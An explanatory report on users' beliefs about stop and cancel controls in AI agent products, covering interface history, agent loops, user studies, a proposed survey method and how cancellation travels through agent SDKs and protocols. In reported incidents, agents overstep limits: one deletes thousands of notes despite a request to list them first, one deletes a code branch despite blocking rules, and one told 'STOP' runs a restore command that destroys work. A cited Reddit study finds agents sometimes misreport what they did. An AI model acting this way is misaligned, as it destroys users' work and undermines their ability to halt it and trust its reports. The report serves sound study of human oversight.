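# What users believe the stop and cancel controls in AI agent products do

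## Stop, cancel and undo in ordinary software and in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and paying for things. Most agent products let the user halt a run, usually with a button marked stop, cancel or pause. Here, "stop control" means any button, key, command or typed message used to halt a running agent.

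Suppose a user asks an agent to email ten customers about a price change, notices after four emails have gone out that the price is wrong, and presses stop. The user probably wants the agent to send no more emails and, if possible, to recall the four already sent. Pressing stop will usually keep the model from taking its next step, but it will not recall those four emails. The fifth may still go out if the software was already sending it when the user pressed stop.

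The user's next step depends on their *mental model*, their working belief about what a system does and how it will respond. Few people put theirs into words. One user may believe that stop only prevents further actions, while another believes it also reverses what the agent has already done. Someone who thinks pressing stop recalled the four emails will not write to those customers with the right price. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public reports about coding agents, examines a closely related belief, about the boundary a person relies on when letting an agent proceed without asking again.

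### The rule about Cancel and Stop

Interface designers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and for a while they had a clear answer. John Sullivan's *What "Cancel" Means*, a short note for Macintosh developers from January 1990 (preserved in Apple's *HIN Stack 2.0.2*, 1990), defines Cancel as "dismiss this operation, with no side effects." If the program cannot return to the state it was in before the operation began, the developer must label the button Stop instead of Cancel. Stop halts the operation early and leaves in place whatever it has already done.

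Sullivan illustrated the difference with two progress boxes for a command that inserts a file into a document. Clicking Cancel in one box returns the document to its state before the command, while clicking Stop in the other ends the insertion but keeps the text already inserted. The two boxes look nearly the same, and users can tell only from the word on the button what state the document will be in afterwards.

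Following the rule takes a lot of programming work. Another of Sullivan's examples is a box in which the user creates, removes and modifies formats. Its closing button reads OK, because clicking it keeps the changes. A Cancel button would have to delete every format created since the box opened, restore every format removed, and reverse every modification. Where that was too hard, developers could leave out the Cancel button. An older developer document from Apple notes that a dialog box which stays open while the user works elsewhere typically has no Cancel button, because the last action is difficult to revoke. It may still have a Stop button for long printing or searching jobs.

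GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, adopted the same rule. In a 2002 exchange about its file manager, the developer Darin Adler objected to using "cancel" on a button that only stopped a transfer partway through. Benson (2002), in *New Progress Dialog Behaviour*, agreed and pointed to the draft GNOME guidelines. According to the guideline page *Allowing Interruptions*, developers should let users stop a command even when stopping cannot reverse its effects, but should reserve Cancel for operations that the program can abandon cleanly. When a user presses Stop, the program should open a box that warns of the side effects and offers two buttons, labelled "Continue Deleting" and "Stop Deleting" for a deletion, because users would have to guess what a plain Yes or No meant.

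That warning box works better for a long file deletion than for the ten emails. Unless the program pauses sending while the box is open, emails five and six go out while the user reads the warning.

The rule had reached GNOME's documentation writers by 2008. Benson (2008), in *File operations dialog redesign*, quoted the guideline in full to Shaun McCance, who had just said that Cancel describes something the user can back out of completely. Two months later McCance (2008), in *Word-a-Day*, proposed similar glossary entries for both words.

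A change to Wireshark, a program that records and inspects network traffic, is an example of following the rule. Its progress window had always had a Cancel button. The change required each part of the program that opens a progress window to specify the accurate label, so the button now said Stop for loading, saving, printing and exporting, and Cancel for merging files and searching. According to a comment in the code, someone might want to stop a load partway because the packets already loaded may be enough to work with, and a very large file can take minutes or hours to finish. When users want those partial results, stopping is more useful to them than cancelling.

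Microsoft had the same rule. Its *Windows 7 Dialog Boxes (Design basics)* also lets the developer change the label from Cancel to Stop during an operation, once the previous state can no longer be restored. An email agent that followed this advice would show Cancel while drafting and Stop once it had sent the first message. Microsoft's *UX checklist for desktop applications* adds a third label, Close, for an operation that has already finished.

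### What became of the rule

Current guidelines have mostly dropped the distinction between cancelling and stopping. Both of those Microsoft pages now open with a notice that the guide dates from Windows 7 and has not been updated since, but that much of it still applies in principle. The company's newer design system offers little to replace it. Microsoft's *Progress bar* calls for a Close button in the upper right if the user can cancel the task, but does not distinguish cancelling from stopping.

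Apple's *Progress indicators* departs further from the 1990 note. It recommends a Cancel button where interrupting does no harm. Where interrupting might do harm, it recommends a Pause button in addition to Cancel, with an alert if the user would lose progress. Cancel therefore covers both situations, and the alert gives the warning that the button's label used to give. Sullivan was concerned about partial work that stays behind, whereas the newer page gives the example of a half-downloaded file that disappears. Sullivan's concern is the relevant one for someone whose agent has sent four wrong emails.

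GNOME's *Progress Bars* now suggests "pause and/or cancel buttons" for potentially destructive operations, but gives no rule for choosing between "stop" and "cancel". A contributor proposed changing a tooltip in GNOME's file manager from "Stop Operation" to "Cancel" because, according to GNOME's *Progress UI*, the new text would be "less wordy".

K3b, a disc-burning program, moved the other way in January 2026, when Marten (2026), in *JobProgressDialog*, changed Cancel to Stop. Previously, clicking Cancel brought up the question "Do you really want to cancel?" with two buttons, OK and Cancel, and the second Cancel kept the disc burning. Marten wanted to fix that confusion, and the commit message does not mention the old rule. The software consultancy SSW advises the reverse of that rule in *Long Process*, arguing that Cancel is clear and Stop is ambiguous because it might also mean Pause.

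Users probably never shared the designers' understanding. In an old bug report to KDE, another Linux desktop, a user described cancelling a move operation and finding the files split between two folders. The user took Cancel in a graphical program to mean "return me to the previous state". A developer replied that it means "abort as soon as possible", and that every file manager works that way. This is one thread among technically minded people, so it doesn't show how common either belief was, but it does show that two competent users understood the same button in incompatible ways.

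Developers in that thread also made the best case against making every cancel an undo. Some operations, such as burning a disc, cannot be reversed, and others take time to reverse. One commenter imagined a traveller who is fifteen minutes into moving a large folder when the plane starts boarding. The traveller presses Cancel to shut the computer down, and the program spends another fifteen minutes putting everything back. Someone who presses stop in a hurry may care more about stopping quickly than about restoring the files, and a single button gives them no way to indicate which they want.

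Programmers use "cancel" in a weaker sense than either side of that argument. In the Windows programming interface, calling the Cancel method submits a request and does not wait for the operation to acknowledge it, according to Microsoft's *Cancellation of Windows Runtime activities is asynchronous* (2026). A program that needs to know when the work has stopped has to wait for a separate signal. If it displays "cancelled" as soon as it sends the request, the operation may still be running.

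### How an agent acts

The old rule assumed that the programmer knew the operation in advance, such as inserting a file or merging two captures. With an agent, the model chooses the operations as it goes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software puts the user's request and some instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer to the user or a *tool call*, which is a request for the software to do something, such as run a command or send an email. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This *agent loop* repeats until the model returns a final answer. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

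Anthropic's developer documentation illustrates the loop with a small job in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model first requests a test run, and the software reports three failures. The model then requests to read two files. On the third pass, it requests an edit and another test run, and the tests pass. On the fourth pass, it requests nothing and writes that it has fixed the bug.

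The model itself never accesses a file or sends an email. It writes a request, and other software carries it out. The same documentation allows the model to request several tool calls in one pass, so the effect of pressing stop depends partly on what the model has already requested. If the email agent's model requests one email at a time, preventing its next step after the fourth email means the remaining six customers aren't contacted. If it requested all ten at once, it finished its part before the first email was sent, and stopping only the model changes nothing. The software would also have to discard the six requests still waiting. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) treats this as one decision among several, and asks designers to define what a stop means for running tools, open approval requests and any helper agents.

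Some tool calls, such as reading a file, change nothing that matters. Others have a *side effect*, which is a change outside the conversation, such as a deleted file, a sent message or a payment. Each action with a side effect has a *commit point*, the moment after which the tool that performs it can no longer take it back. An email reaches its commit point when the mail service accepts the message for delivery, and a card payment reaches it when the seller's system captures the money. An *in-flight action* is one that has started but has not reached its commit point when the user presses stop.

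The first four of the ten emails are past their commit points. Emails six to ten have not started, so a well-built stop should prevent them all. The fifth is in flight, and it will go out unless the stop reaches the mail tool in time. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) requires that no further effect of the run occur after whoever asked for the stop sees it take effect. Under this standard, the fifth email may still go out, but only before the screen reports that the agent has stopped. The standard does not guarantee a return to an earlier state, so in Sullivan's vocabulary it is a strict definition of Stop and does not cover Cancel.

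Plain chat gives users no practice with these distinctions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that without tools, the model "can only respond with text". A user who stops a chatbot halfway through an answer is left with half an answer, which they can ignore. The text was the whole operation, so stopping it stopped everything the user cared about. Either of Sullivan's labels would fit that button, and a person could press it for years without learning that the two labels mean different things.

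An agent often shows scrolling text in the same sort of window as a chat assistant. But some of that text describes work happening elsewhere, which may continue after the text stops. Bolin writes that Codex's output is "not limited to the assistant message" because its tool calls can change the user's machine. Some products are agents only part of the time. A chat assistant that can reach the user's mailbox is an agent while it is using the mailbox, whatever the product is called.

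### The controls a user meets

Agent products offer several controls that a worried user might use. Only undo or restore applies to what the agent has already done. The others affect what happens next, or only what the user can see.

- Stop generating ends the text the model is writing and, in an agent, usually prevents its next step.
- Cancel task ends a longer job, often one running out of sight on the provider's computers, and the word alone is no evidence that anything goes back to how it was.
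- Pause holds the agent between steps so that the user can resume the same task later.
- Take over hands the user the browser or desktop that the agent was operating, while the task stays open.
- Undo or restore brings back a saved copy of files or of the conversation; in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pressing Esc twice can rewind file edits but not changes to databases, deployments or other remote systems.
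- Closing the window removes the user's view of the run, and an agent on a remote server can carry on without it, much as Microsoft once advised that a long file copy should continue after its parent window closed.
- Disconnecting an account withdraws the agent's permission to use, say, a mailbox, which can block later tool calls but leaves the four sent emails where they are.

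## Finding out what users believe a stop control does

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing what users think a stop control does with what it actually does, though companies may have run such tests privately. The published research on AI agents covers nearby questions, such as how well people know what an agent has already done and whether they feel able to stop it. Together with bug reports and complaints, this research shows that some users overestimate what stopping does and others underestimate it, but not how common any one belief is.

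### The nearest thing to a direct test

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, came closest. They built a control panel called TaskVM, which displays the result the user wants next to what the applications currently show, and compared it with an ordinary chat window. Thirty-seven people, mostly students and researchers, used both to supervise an agent doing office and messaging tasks. The agent's work was prerecorded, so everyone saw the same steps and errors.

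Partway through some tasks, participants answered three multiple-choice questions about the state of the run, including which of the agent's actions had already taken effect. The researchers had set the correct answers in advance. Before answering, each participant rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

With the chat window, participants' average confidence was 71%, but they got all three questions right only 9 times out of 20. The researchers call this overconfidence, though whether it is depends on what participants thought they were rating. If they were rating a typical answer rather than all three answers together, their confidence was about right, because they got 73% of the individual questions correct.

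With TaskVM, participants got all three right 12 times out of 21. There are too few answers to show that the panel helped. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 18 percentage points worse to 42 percentage points better.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, the statement "I knew how to stop or redirect the system when needed." The average was 4.4 with chat and 5.7 with TaskVM, the largest gain on any of the four questions about control. But when they intervened, they succeeded equally often with either interface, 12 times out of 35 at the point of intervention and 18 out of 35 by the end of the task. (No participant succeeded with both interfaces, which is odd and makes these scores hard to interpret.) A product team that only asks users whether they feel in control could record an improvement even if users are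 no better at stopping the agent.

The rating also leaves out what users believe happens to actions the agent has already taken, which is the belief that matters most here. A person can know which button stops an agent and still be wrong about what happens to the four emails it has already sent.

### Thirty incidents with coding agents

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* provides the most detailed evidence from real use. For this paper, the independent researcher Ting Yan studied public bug reports about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The reports come from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults.

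Yan's first search returned 137 reports, of which Yan read 16 in full and kept 13. A second, broader search returned 1,161, which a script ranked by whether they mentioned a consequential action, an expectation of control, and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan read shortened versions of 90 of the highest-ranked reports, kept 15, and then read the full discussion for each of the 15. The 28 reports yielded 30 episodes because three people had described separate incidents in one discussion.

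Yan's main concept is the *perceived control contract*, the boundary people rely on once they stop approving each step. People piece this boundary together from signals that vary widely in reliability. Code may enforce a rule, but a model might not follow a written instruction, and an agent's past behavior doesn't guarantee what it will do next. A stop button can also be part of the contract, since someone may let an agent run mainly because they trust the button to end the run.

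Yan sorted the episodes by how the person's boundary differed from what the software enforced. The last column of this table illustrates how each gap could arise with a stop control, and does not come from the bug reports.

| Kind of gap | Episodes | Example from the bug reports | Possible equivalent for a stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control works as built, but the user can't see what it covers | 17 | Safety rules in a project folder loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool | Stop ends the main agent while a helper agent carries on |
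| Unseen capability: the user doesn't know the agent can do something | 5 | The agent had the user's sign-in email address and put it in the records of ten code changes | The user stops the run without knowing that the agent has scheduled a job for tonight |
| Soft instruction treated as hard: the user relies on a written request as if code enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see a list before any deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes | The user types "stop" and the model misinterprets it |
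| Broken hard control: the user understands the control correctly, and it fails | 3 | The product listed 14 blocking rules as active, and the agent still deleted a branch of the code | The product promises to end a running command, and the command survives |

Making the existing controls more reliable would have helped only in the three cases where hard controls were broken. In the 17 cases of unclear enforcement, the control worked as designed, but the user had no way to see its limits. A stop button could likewise pass every engineering test and still mislead users.

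In 23 of the 30 episodes, users could point to something concrete as the reason for their belief, most often documented behaviour or something in the interface (12 episodes). The wording on and around a stop control is therefore worth testing, because people apparently build their expectations from it.

None of the 30 people noticed the problem before the action began, partly because Yan included only cases where something with real consequences had happened, which excluded anyone who saw trouble coming and stopped the agent in time. Nine noticed during the action, 5 afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. The 16 late discoveries are more informative because by then stopping could only prevent further damage, and what users did next would depend on what they thought stopping had done to the existing damage.

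Attempts to intervene contained the problem fully in 6 episodes, partly in 8 and not at all in 8. In 5 other episodes the person did not try, and in 3 the outcome is unknown. Failures are probably over-represented here too, because a report could qualify for inclusion by describing a failed attempt to intervene or recover.

Three of the episodes are about stopping and restarting.

- A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits the user had not requested. The agent stopped editing. It then ran a command that reverses edits by restoring an earlier version of the files, without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. Even a user who wanted the edits reversed would have wanted that check first.
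- A Codex user stopped a stalled step in which the software was compacting the conversation, that is, shortening it to make room for more. When the user sent the next message, the compaction started again. The stop had ended one attempt and left its cause in place.
- Another Codex user reviewed a safety block and pressed Continue. The logs record 15 identical terminations, and in the last eight the agent ran for only four to eight seconds and made no tool calls. This user had the opposite problem, since pressing Continue gave every appearance of restarting the work and restarted nothing.

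Two more episodes concern the same beliefs. One person set a schedule to end after 17 runs and later counted 116 in their own logs. Another had finished a task after an unexpected shutdown, but after two restarts the newer conversation was gone and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a Continue button. They left it alone because pressing it might have repeated work that had already had real effects. They lacked a basis for any belief about the button rather than holding a false one, and doing nothing was the sensible choice.

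This is good evidence that such failures happen but weak evidence of how often. Yan did all the coding alone and did not do a planned recheck of about a fifth of the episodes. An AI assistant proposed codes and drafted case notes, though Yan made the final decisions. The sample is purposive, so Yan chose cases for their detail and not to represent users in general. Yan was still finding new kinds of fault in each batch of 30 reports when the reading stopped, so the list of failures is incomplete.

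The people in these reports were also mostly experienced developers, with access to logs, saved versions of their files and often the product's source code. Yan hypothesizes that people with less visibility into their agents would do worse. Bug reports are also hard to use for studying beliefs, because people described their expectations only after the agent had surprised them, and nobody had asked them beforehand what they thought a stop would do.

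### Beliefs that err in both directions

Less experienced users have a different worry about stopping an agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who often used chatbots but had never used an agent. The participants used two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, to plan holidays, make slides and budget a stipend. Manus invited them to send further messages while it was working, but some hesitated because they thought a new message might disrupt the agent or make it lose its progress.

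Fear of losing progress can keep people from stopping an agent. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people tend to avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and expensive. Its argument is conceptual, about automated systems in general, and includes no measurements of agent users. The argument still fits what the Manus users said, and it suggests that a user who overestimates what they would lose by stopping may let a bad run continue.

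Users who fear that pressing stop will undo the agent's work are sometimes right. In *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user of the code editor and its built-in agent complained that pressing stop to check something before the agent continued had rolled back every change since the last prompt. This had happened several times, and the user had not always noticed. The user realized that earlier work was missing only several prompts later, when old bugs reappeared, and by then it was hard to work out which changes to restore.

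This user believed that stop would halt the agent and keep the partial work, which is what Sullivan, in a 1990 note for Macintosh developers, said the word should mean. Cursor instead rolled the work back, which Sullivan called Cancel. The user did not object to rollback itself, but pointed out that Cursor already had a separate icon for it.

Someone apparently on Cursor's staff accepted the user's account of what stop did, called the behaviour "a real problem" and said the team would review it. In the meantime, they advised saving small steps in Git, a tool that keeps earlier versions of files. The complaint is about a November 2025 build, and Cursor may have changed the behaviour since. Another user on the same version reported that the agent's edits kept disappearing without any stop, so a second fault may have contributed.

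So a person who expects stop to discard the agent's edits would have been right about that version of Cursor, but would be wrong about a product that keeps them. People who wrongly think stop reverses everything may leave harmful effects in place, like the wrong price in four customers' inboxes, while people who wrongly think it reverses nothing may lose good work without realising it.

Users can also be wrong about whether they will get a chance to stop the agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. In one task the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused for review.

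That student was describing how the agent should behave, which differs from predicting that it would pause. But a user who counts on a pause will plan to stop the agent then, and will realise there is no pause only after the email has gone. In a scheduling task, 8 of the 20 were surprised that the agent had also saved a file to their folder. A user who doesn't know that a file exists can't have an accurate belief about whether it will remain after they stop the agent.

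The novices in the study by Shome and colleagues had trouble with other controls as well. One wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button to limit how long it worked on each prompt. Either they had overlooked the controls on the screen or those controls did not do what they wanted. Operator repeatedly prompted users to press Take Over to sign in to Google Slides. Some thought this meant they had to make the slides themselves, and one said, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

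Many users also did not realise that Operator had frozen, because it displayed no error message. Some blamed their own computer's settings. These users did not know that the agent needed stopping, so the question of what stop does had not yet arisen for them. The study covered only two products, and all its participants were from the United States and relatively young.

Experienced users run into situations that call for a stop. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people who regularly delegate tasks to agents. Each read short scenarios describing five of 23 kinds of failure. Of the 17 who read about an agent that keeps running without making progress, 11 had experienced it. For a related failure, in which the agent starts repeating work, one participant had a personal rule of stopping it and reconsidering the approach. The researchers did not ask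 what participants thought a stopped agent would leave behind.

### How to measure the belief

The missing study would not be difficult to run. Researchers could show people a half-finished task, ask which effects will remain after a stop, and score their answers against what the product does. This is a new proposal, and nobody has tried it yet.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example of the ten emails has also changed a price list, started a helper agent to look up phone numbers, and scheduled a follow-up message for tomorrow. It has sent four emails, it is sending the fifth, and five are waiting. The participant sees the agent's screen, with the stop control visible, and presses it. The screen then freezes so that the participant can't see what the control did.

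The first question should be open: "What will happen now, and what will be left as it is?" Participants would learn from more specific questions that some effects might survive, which they may not have considered. They should see a list like this one only after answering.

| Question | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Are the four sent emails still in the customers' inboxes? | Thinking that stop recalls messages |
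| Will the fifth email go out? | Being certain about an in-flight action when the result depends on timing |
| Will emails six to ten go out? | Misjudging what happens to actions that are waiting |
| Is the agent's change to the price list still there? | Expecting stop to undo edits that it keeps, or to keep edits that it undoes |
| Is the helper agent still looking up phone numbers? | Thinking that one press reaches everything the agent started |
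| Will tomorrow's follow-up message go out? | Overlooking work that the agent has scheduled for later |
| Can the agent resume the task from this point? | Thinking that stopping loses all progress, or that resuming is always possible |

Each question needs three answers: "yes", "no", and "it could go either way". Participants should rate their confidence in each answer separately, which avoids the ambiguity in the single rating that Yang and colleagues used. The last question should ask what the participant would do next, because someone may correctly say that the four emails are still in the inboxes but not think of writing to those customers.

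Showing people a written scenario works better than asking them whether stop has ever surprised them. Mittal and colleagues first asked participants to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only about half described a specific, relevant failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. After participants read the scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each kind. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery, for example, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced it.

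The correct answers have to come from the product itself. The team should run the same task, press stop at the same point, and check the mail server's log, the price list, the list of running processes and the schedule rather than rely on the agent's own summary. About one in ten of the thousands of failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit posts involved an agent misreporting what it had done. The team should also repeat the run several times. If the fifth email goes out in only some runs, the correct answer to that question is "it could go either way".

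The score should separate people who expect stop to undo or prevent too much from people who expect it to undo or prevent too little, because the two groups need different information and an average would hide the difference. If a product never reverses anything, a participant who assumes that every change stays will score well without understanding much. A second task in which stop does restore the files, as it did for the Cursor user, would catch this.

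If a product has several controls, researchers need to repeat the questions for each one. *Richard (2026)* describes a voice assistant in which ending the conversation leaves the task running, muting affects only notifications, and the cancel command requests that the work stop. Changes already made in other systems have to be handled separately. A user might reasonably think that ending the conversation ends the task, and a test that covered only the cancel command would miss that belief.

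To compare labels, the team should randomly assign participants to see "Stop", "Cancel" or a longer label such as "Stop and keep changes", with everything else on the screen identical. Each person should see only one label, because seeing two would suggest that they mean different things. This would also test whether users still understand the old rule about "Stop" and "Cancel". If they do, those who see "Cancel" should be more likely than those who see "Stop" to say that the change to the price list is gone.

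### How many people the test needs

Suppose half of the people who see the current label answer the main question correctly, and the team wants to detect a rise to 65% with a new label. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of detecting a real one. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

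n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.65 and p is their average, 0.575. The first square root comes to 0.699 and the second to 0.691. The top of the fraction is then about 3.81, and dividing by 0.0225 gives 169. The team therefore needs about 170 people per group, or 340 to compare two labels.

Detecting a smaller difference takes many more people, nearly 390 per group for a rise from 50% to 60%. Comparing three labels with each other also takes more people, about 227 per group for the original 15-point rise, because each extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Asking each person seven questions doesn't reduce these numbers, since one person's answers tend to be correlated. The team should choose its main question before collecting data, and the one about the four sent emails is a good candidate.

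A team that only wants to know how common a mistake is needs fewer people, since about 100 are enough to estimate a percentage to within 10 points. Finding out which mistakes exist takes fewer still, and should come first, because a questionnaire can only catch mistakes that its writers thought of. Interviews or drawings would work for this. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction (2026)*, a workshop on methods for studying such beliefs, cites a study that used drawings to explore how people picture the surroundings of conversational agents. Asking a dozen people to draw what happens to the ten emails after a stop might show whether they picture a queue or a helper agent at all.

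Developers who read logs every day and people using their first agent probably start with different beliefs, so a combined result could describe neither group. To compare labels within each group, the team needs about 170 people per label in each. Participants answering questions about a frozen screen are also calm, while someone who has just seen the wrong price go out to a fourth customer has only a second or two to decide. Part of the sample should therefore answer the main question under a short time limit.

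## Tracing what one press of stop reaches

The app that displays a stop button often does little of the agent's work. The model runs on a provider's servers, the tools may run on several other computers, and a hotel or bank completes the last step on its own systems. When a user presses stop, the request has to travel from the app to each of these systems. Some may keep working because they never receive the request, receive it too late, or cannot carry it out.

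Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a work trip. The agent has booked a flight and is submitting payment for a hotel. A helper agent is emailing colleagues about the trip, and the main agent has scheduled a reminder for tomorrow. The user notices that the dates are wrong and presses stop.

### The text on the screen and the model's output

Even in a plain chat, a stop button should both keep new text off the screen and make the model stop producing it. The text arrives over an open connection, or *stream*. The app controls the screen, so it can always keep new text from appearing by closing the stream or ignoring what comes through it. But the model runs on the provider's server, which doesn't necessarily stop when the stream closes.

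In OpenAI's Agents API, which developers use to run agents on OpenAI's servers, canceling an agent's work and closing the stream that reports it are separate actions. According to OpenAI's guide to session events, an app cancels a *turn*, the work an agent does in response to a message, by sending a cancellation event. Turns run asynchronously, according to another part of OpenAI's documentation, so the app can follow one through a stream or wait for notices that the session has changed state. If the stream breaks, the app can reconnect and retrieve the saved work without sending the task again. A stop button that only closed the stream would therefore probably leave the turn running.

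Cancelling a turn leaves the conversation in place, and OpenAI recommends it to developers who want to end the current work without deleting the session. It is less clear whether the conversation keeps a half-written answer. The API delivers text in fragments and then sends the complete version. An app that reconnects can recover completed work but not every fragment it missed. The user might see half a list of hotels that isn't in the saved conversation. If they then write "book the second one", the model may not have the list.

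The events guide gives no rule for what a cancelled turn costs. Providers usually charge developers for the text a model reads and writes, so if the model keeps writing after text stops appearing on the screen, the developer is probably charged for that too. A developer can check by stopping a long answer after its first few words and comparing the recorded usage with the text that appeared.

The text can also stop before the run does. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, may still be saving the conversation, finalising approvals or shortening the history after the last word appears. OpenAI therefore counts a run as complete only when its stream of events ends, and the JavaScript version of the library has a separate completion signal for developers to wait for.

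When a user stops an agent in Slack, the workplace messaging service, Slack controls only the streamed text, and the app's developer controls the rest. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, when the user clicks the stop button, Slack halts any messages the agent's app was streaming and sends the app an event. The app should then stop its work, clean up, confirm to the user that the work has stopped, and change the session's status, which does not change automatically. The text could freeze at once while an app that ignores the event goes on to pay for a hotel.

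Slack prevents one version of this problem by showing users a loading indicator they can't click, instead of a stop button, when an app hasn't subscribed to the event. But an app can subscribe to the event and still not act on it.

### The agent loop

The agent loop is usually the easiest layer to stop, because the software only has to not start another pass. The program running the loop controls this. For a coding agent, that program may be on the user's laptop, and for a hosted agent, it is on the provider's server.

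Developers still have to decide what happens to the pass that is under way. By default, cancelling a streamed run in OpenAI's Agents SDK stops it immediately, but the developer can let the current turn (one pass of the loop) finish first. An immediate stop may leave the app without the result of the hotel payment. Waiting gets the result, but if the model requested three bookings in that pass, all three go ahead.

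Definable, another framework for building agents, stops after a smaller unit of work. According to Definable's *agentic loop*, the software finishes its "current atomic operation", one it won't split, and then stops. How much this protects the user depends on the size of the operation. If each email is a separate operation, one more colleague may get the wrong dates, but if a single operation emails the whole department, everyone in it gets them.

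OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes a feature with which the model can continue working after it requests a tool and before the app returns the result. Several tool calls may therefore be open when the user presses stop, and the software has to track each one.

OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, makes the resulting choice explicit. OpenRouter's *async tools* lists three settings for tools that are still running when the model finishes its answer:

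- "Drain", the default, waits for the tools and lets the model include their results.
- "Detach" returns immediately, leaves the tools running and drops their results.
- "Cancel" aborts the tools.

These settings cover a run that ends normally, but developers have to make the same decision for the stop button. If an app detaches its tools when the user presses stop, it leaves *orphaned work*, which is a process, helper agent or queued job that keeps running after its parent run has stopped.

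### The tool call in flight

Who can halt a running tool depends on where it runs. According to *Tools*, a guide to OpenAI's Agents SDK, some tools run on OpenAI's servers, while the tools for operating a computer and applying file edits always run in the developer's environment. The tool for running typed commands can run in either place. Developers can also let an agent call functions in their own code, and OpenAI's *Functions* notes that these can run on the developer's server. If the hotel payment is one of those functions, cancelling the turn at OpenAI doesn't by itself stop the payment, so the developer has to pass the stop on to the function.

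Whether pressing stop can interrupt a running function also depends on how the developer wrote it. Python frameworks often run an ordinary, or *synchronous*, function in a separate thread, and Python offers no safe way to kill a thread from outside. The framework can cancel an *asynchronous* function at a point where it pauses to wait for something.

According to Pydantic's documentation for its agent framework, when an ordinary function exceeds its time limit, the framework stops waiting for it, but "the worker thread runs to completion". Meanwhile, the model receives a message that the tool timed out and a prompt to try again. If the function was submitting the hotel payment, the agent could pay twice. A stop button also leaves the function running in any Python framework that runs ordinary functions in threads, although the model shouldn't retry once the loop has ended.

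Asynchronous functions are easier to stop, but cancelling one ends only the local work. If the payment request has already gone to the hotel, cancelling the function ends the wait for a reply but doesn't affect the request.

### What the standards promise

When a tool or helper agent belongs to someone else, the stop request usually travels through a shared protocol, and none of the protocols below guarantees that the work will stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI apps to tools. Its *Cancellation* (2026) covers ordinary requests, and its *Tasks* covers an optional extension for long-running ones. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents that different companies may have built, and the Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents.

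| Standard | What the receiver has to do | What the sender finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol, ordinary request | It should stop, but may ignore the cancellation if it has finished the work, doesn't recognise the request or cannot cancel it | Usually nothing, because a cancelled request should get no response |
| Model Context Protocol, long-running task | It must acknowledge the cancellation, but need not stop | Only that the cancellation arrived, unless the sender checks the task's status later |
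| A2A | It attempts to cancel, but "success is not guaranteed" | The task's updated state, or an error if the task is past cancelling |
| Agent Client Protocol | It may cancel the request and everything nested under it | A response to the original request, whether or not the receiver cancelled it |

The sender's lack of information is a serious problem for the hotel payment. Under MCP's rules for ordinary requests, the app should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled, including confirmation of a payment that went through just before the cancellation arrived. This rule is a "should", not a "must", so an app can keep late responses, and one that handles payments ought to. The Agent Client Protocol avoids the problem by requiring a response even when a request is cancelled.

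MCP also treats a lost connection very differently from OpenAI's Agents API. When the app reaches a tool over the web, closing the response stream cancels the request, and the tool's server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. The server therefore handles a phone losing its signal the same way as a user pressing stop. Since July 2026, the app can no longer resume a broken stream. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it has to send the request again as a new one. If the first request already resulted in payment for the hotel, the second may result in another. OpenAI advises developers of function tools to check the outcome before rerunning a function that might have succeeded but has no saved result, and that advice applies here.

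For long-running tasks, the tool's server can respond to a request with a task number instead of a result, and the task then keeps running if the connection closes. The server determines which response to give, so closing the connection may end one tool call and leave the next one running. To cancel a task, the app has to send a separate request. Even then, the task may finish normally, because the server determines "whether and when to honor" the request.

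The extension lets the app delete its records of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without checking how the task ended. An app that does so can truthfully tell the user only that it requested a cancellation, which is also what the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that apps display for ordinary requests. MCP's overview of tasks defines the status "cancelled" as "The operation was cancelled (not always honored)". This could mean that a task doesn't always reach that status, or that a task can have the status while its work continues, and an app should allow for both.

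A cancellation can fail because of timing, even when every program follows the rules. When the Model Context Protocol's Ruby library works over the web, it sends a tool request and its cancellation as separate messages, and the cancellation may arrive first. The tool's server may ignore the cancellation because it hasn't yet received the request. When the request arrives, it can then run in full. The library reports "cancelled" to the app whichever message arrives first.

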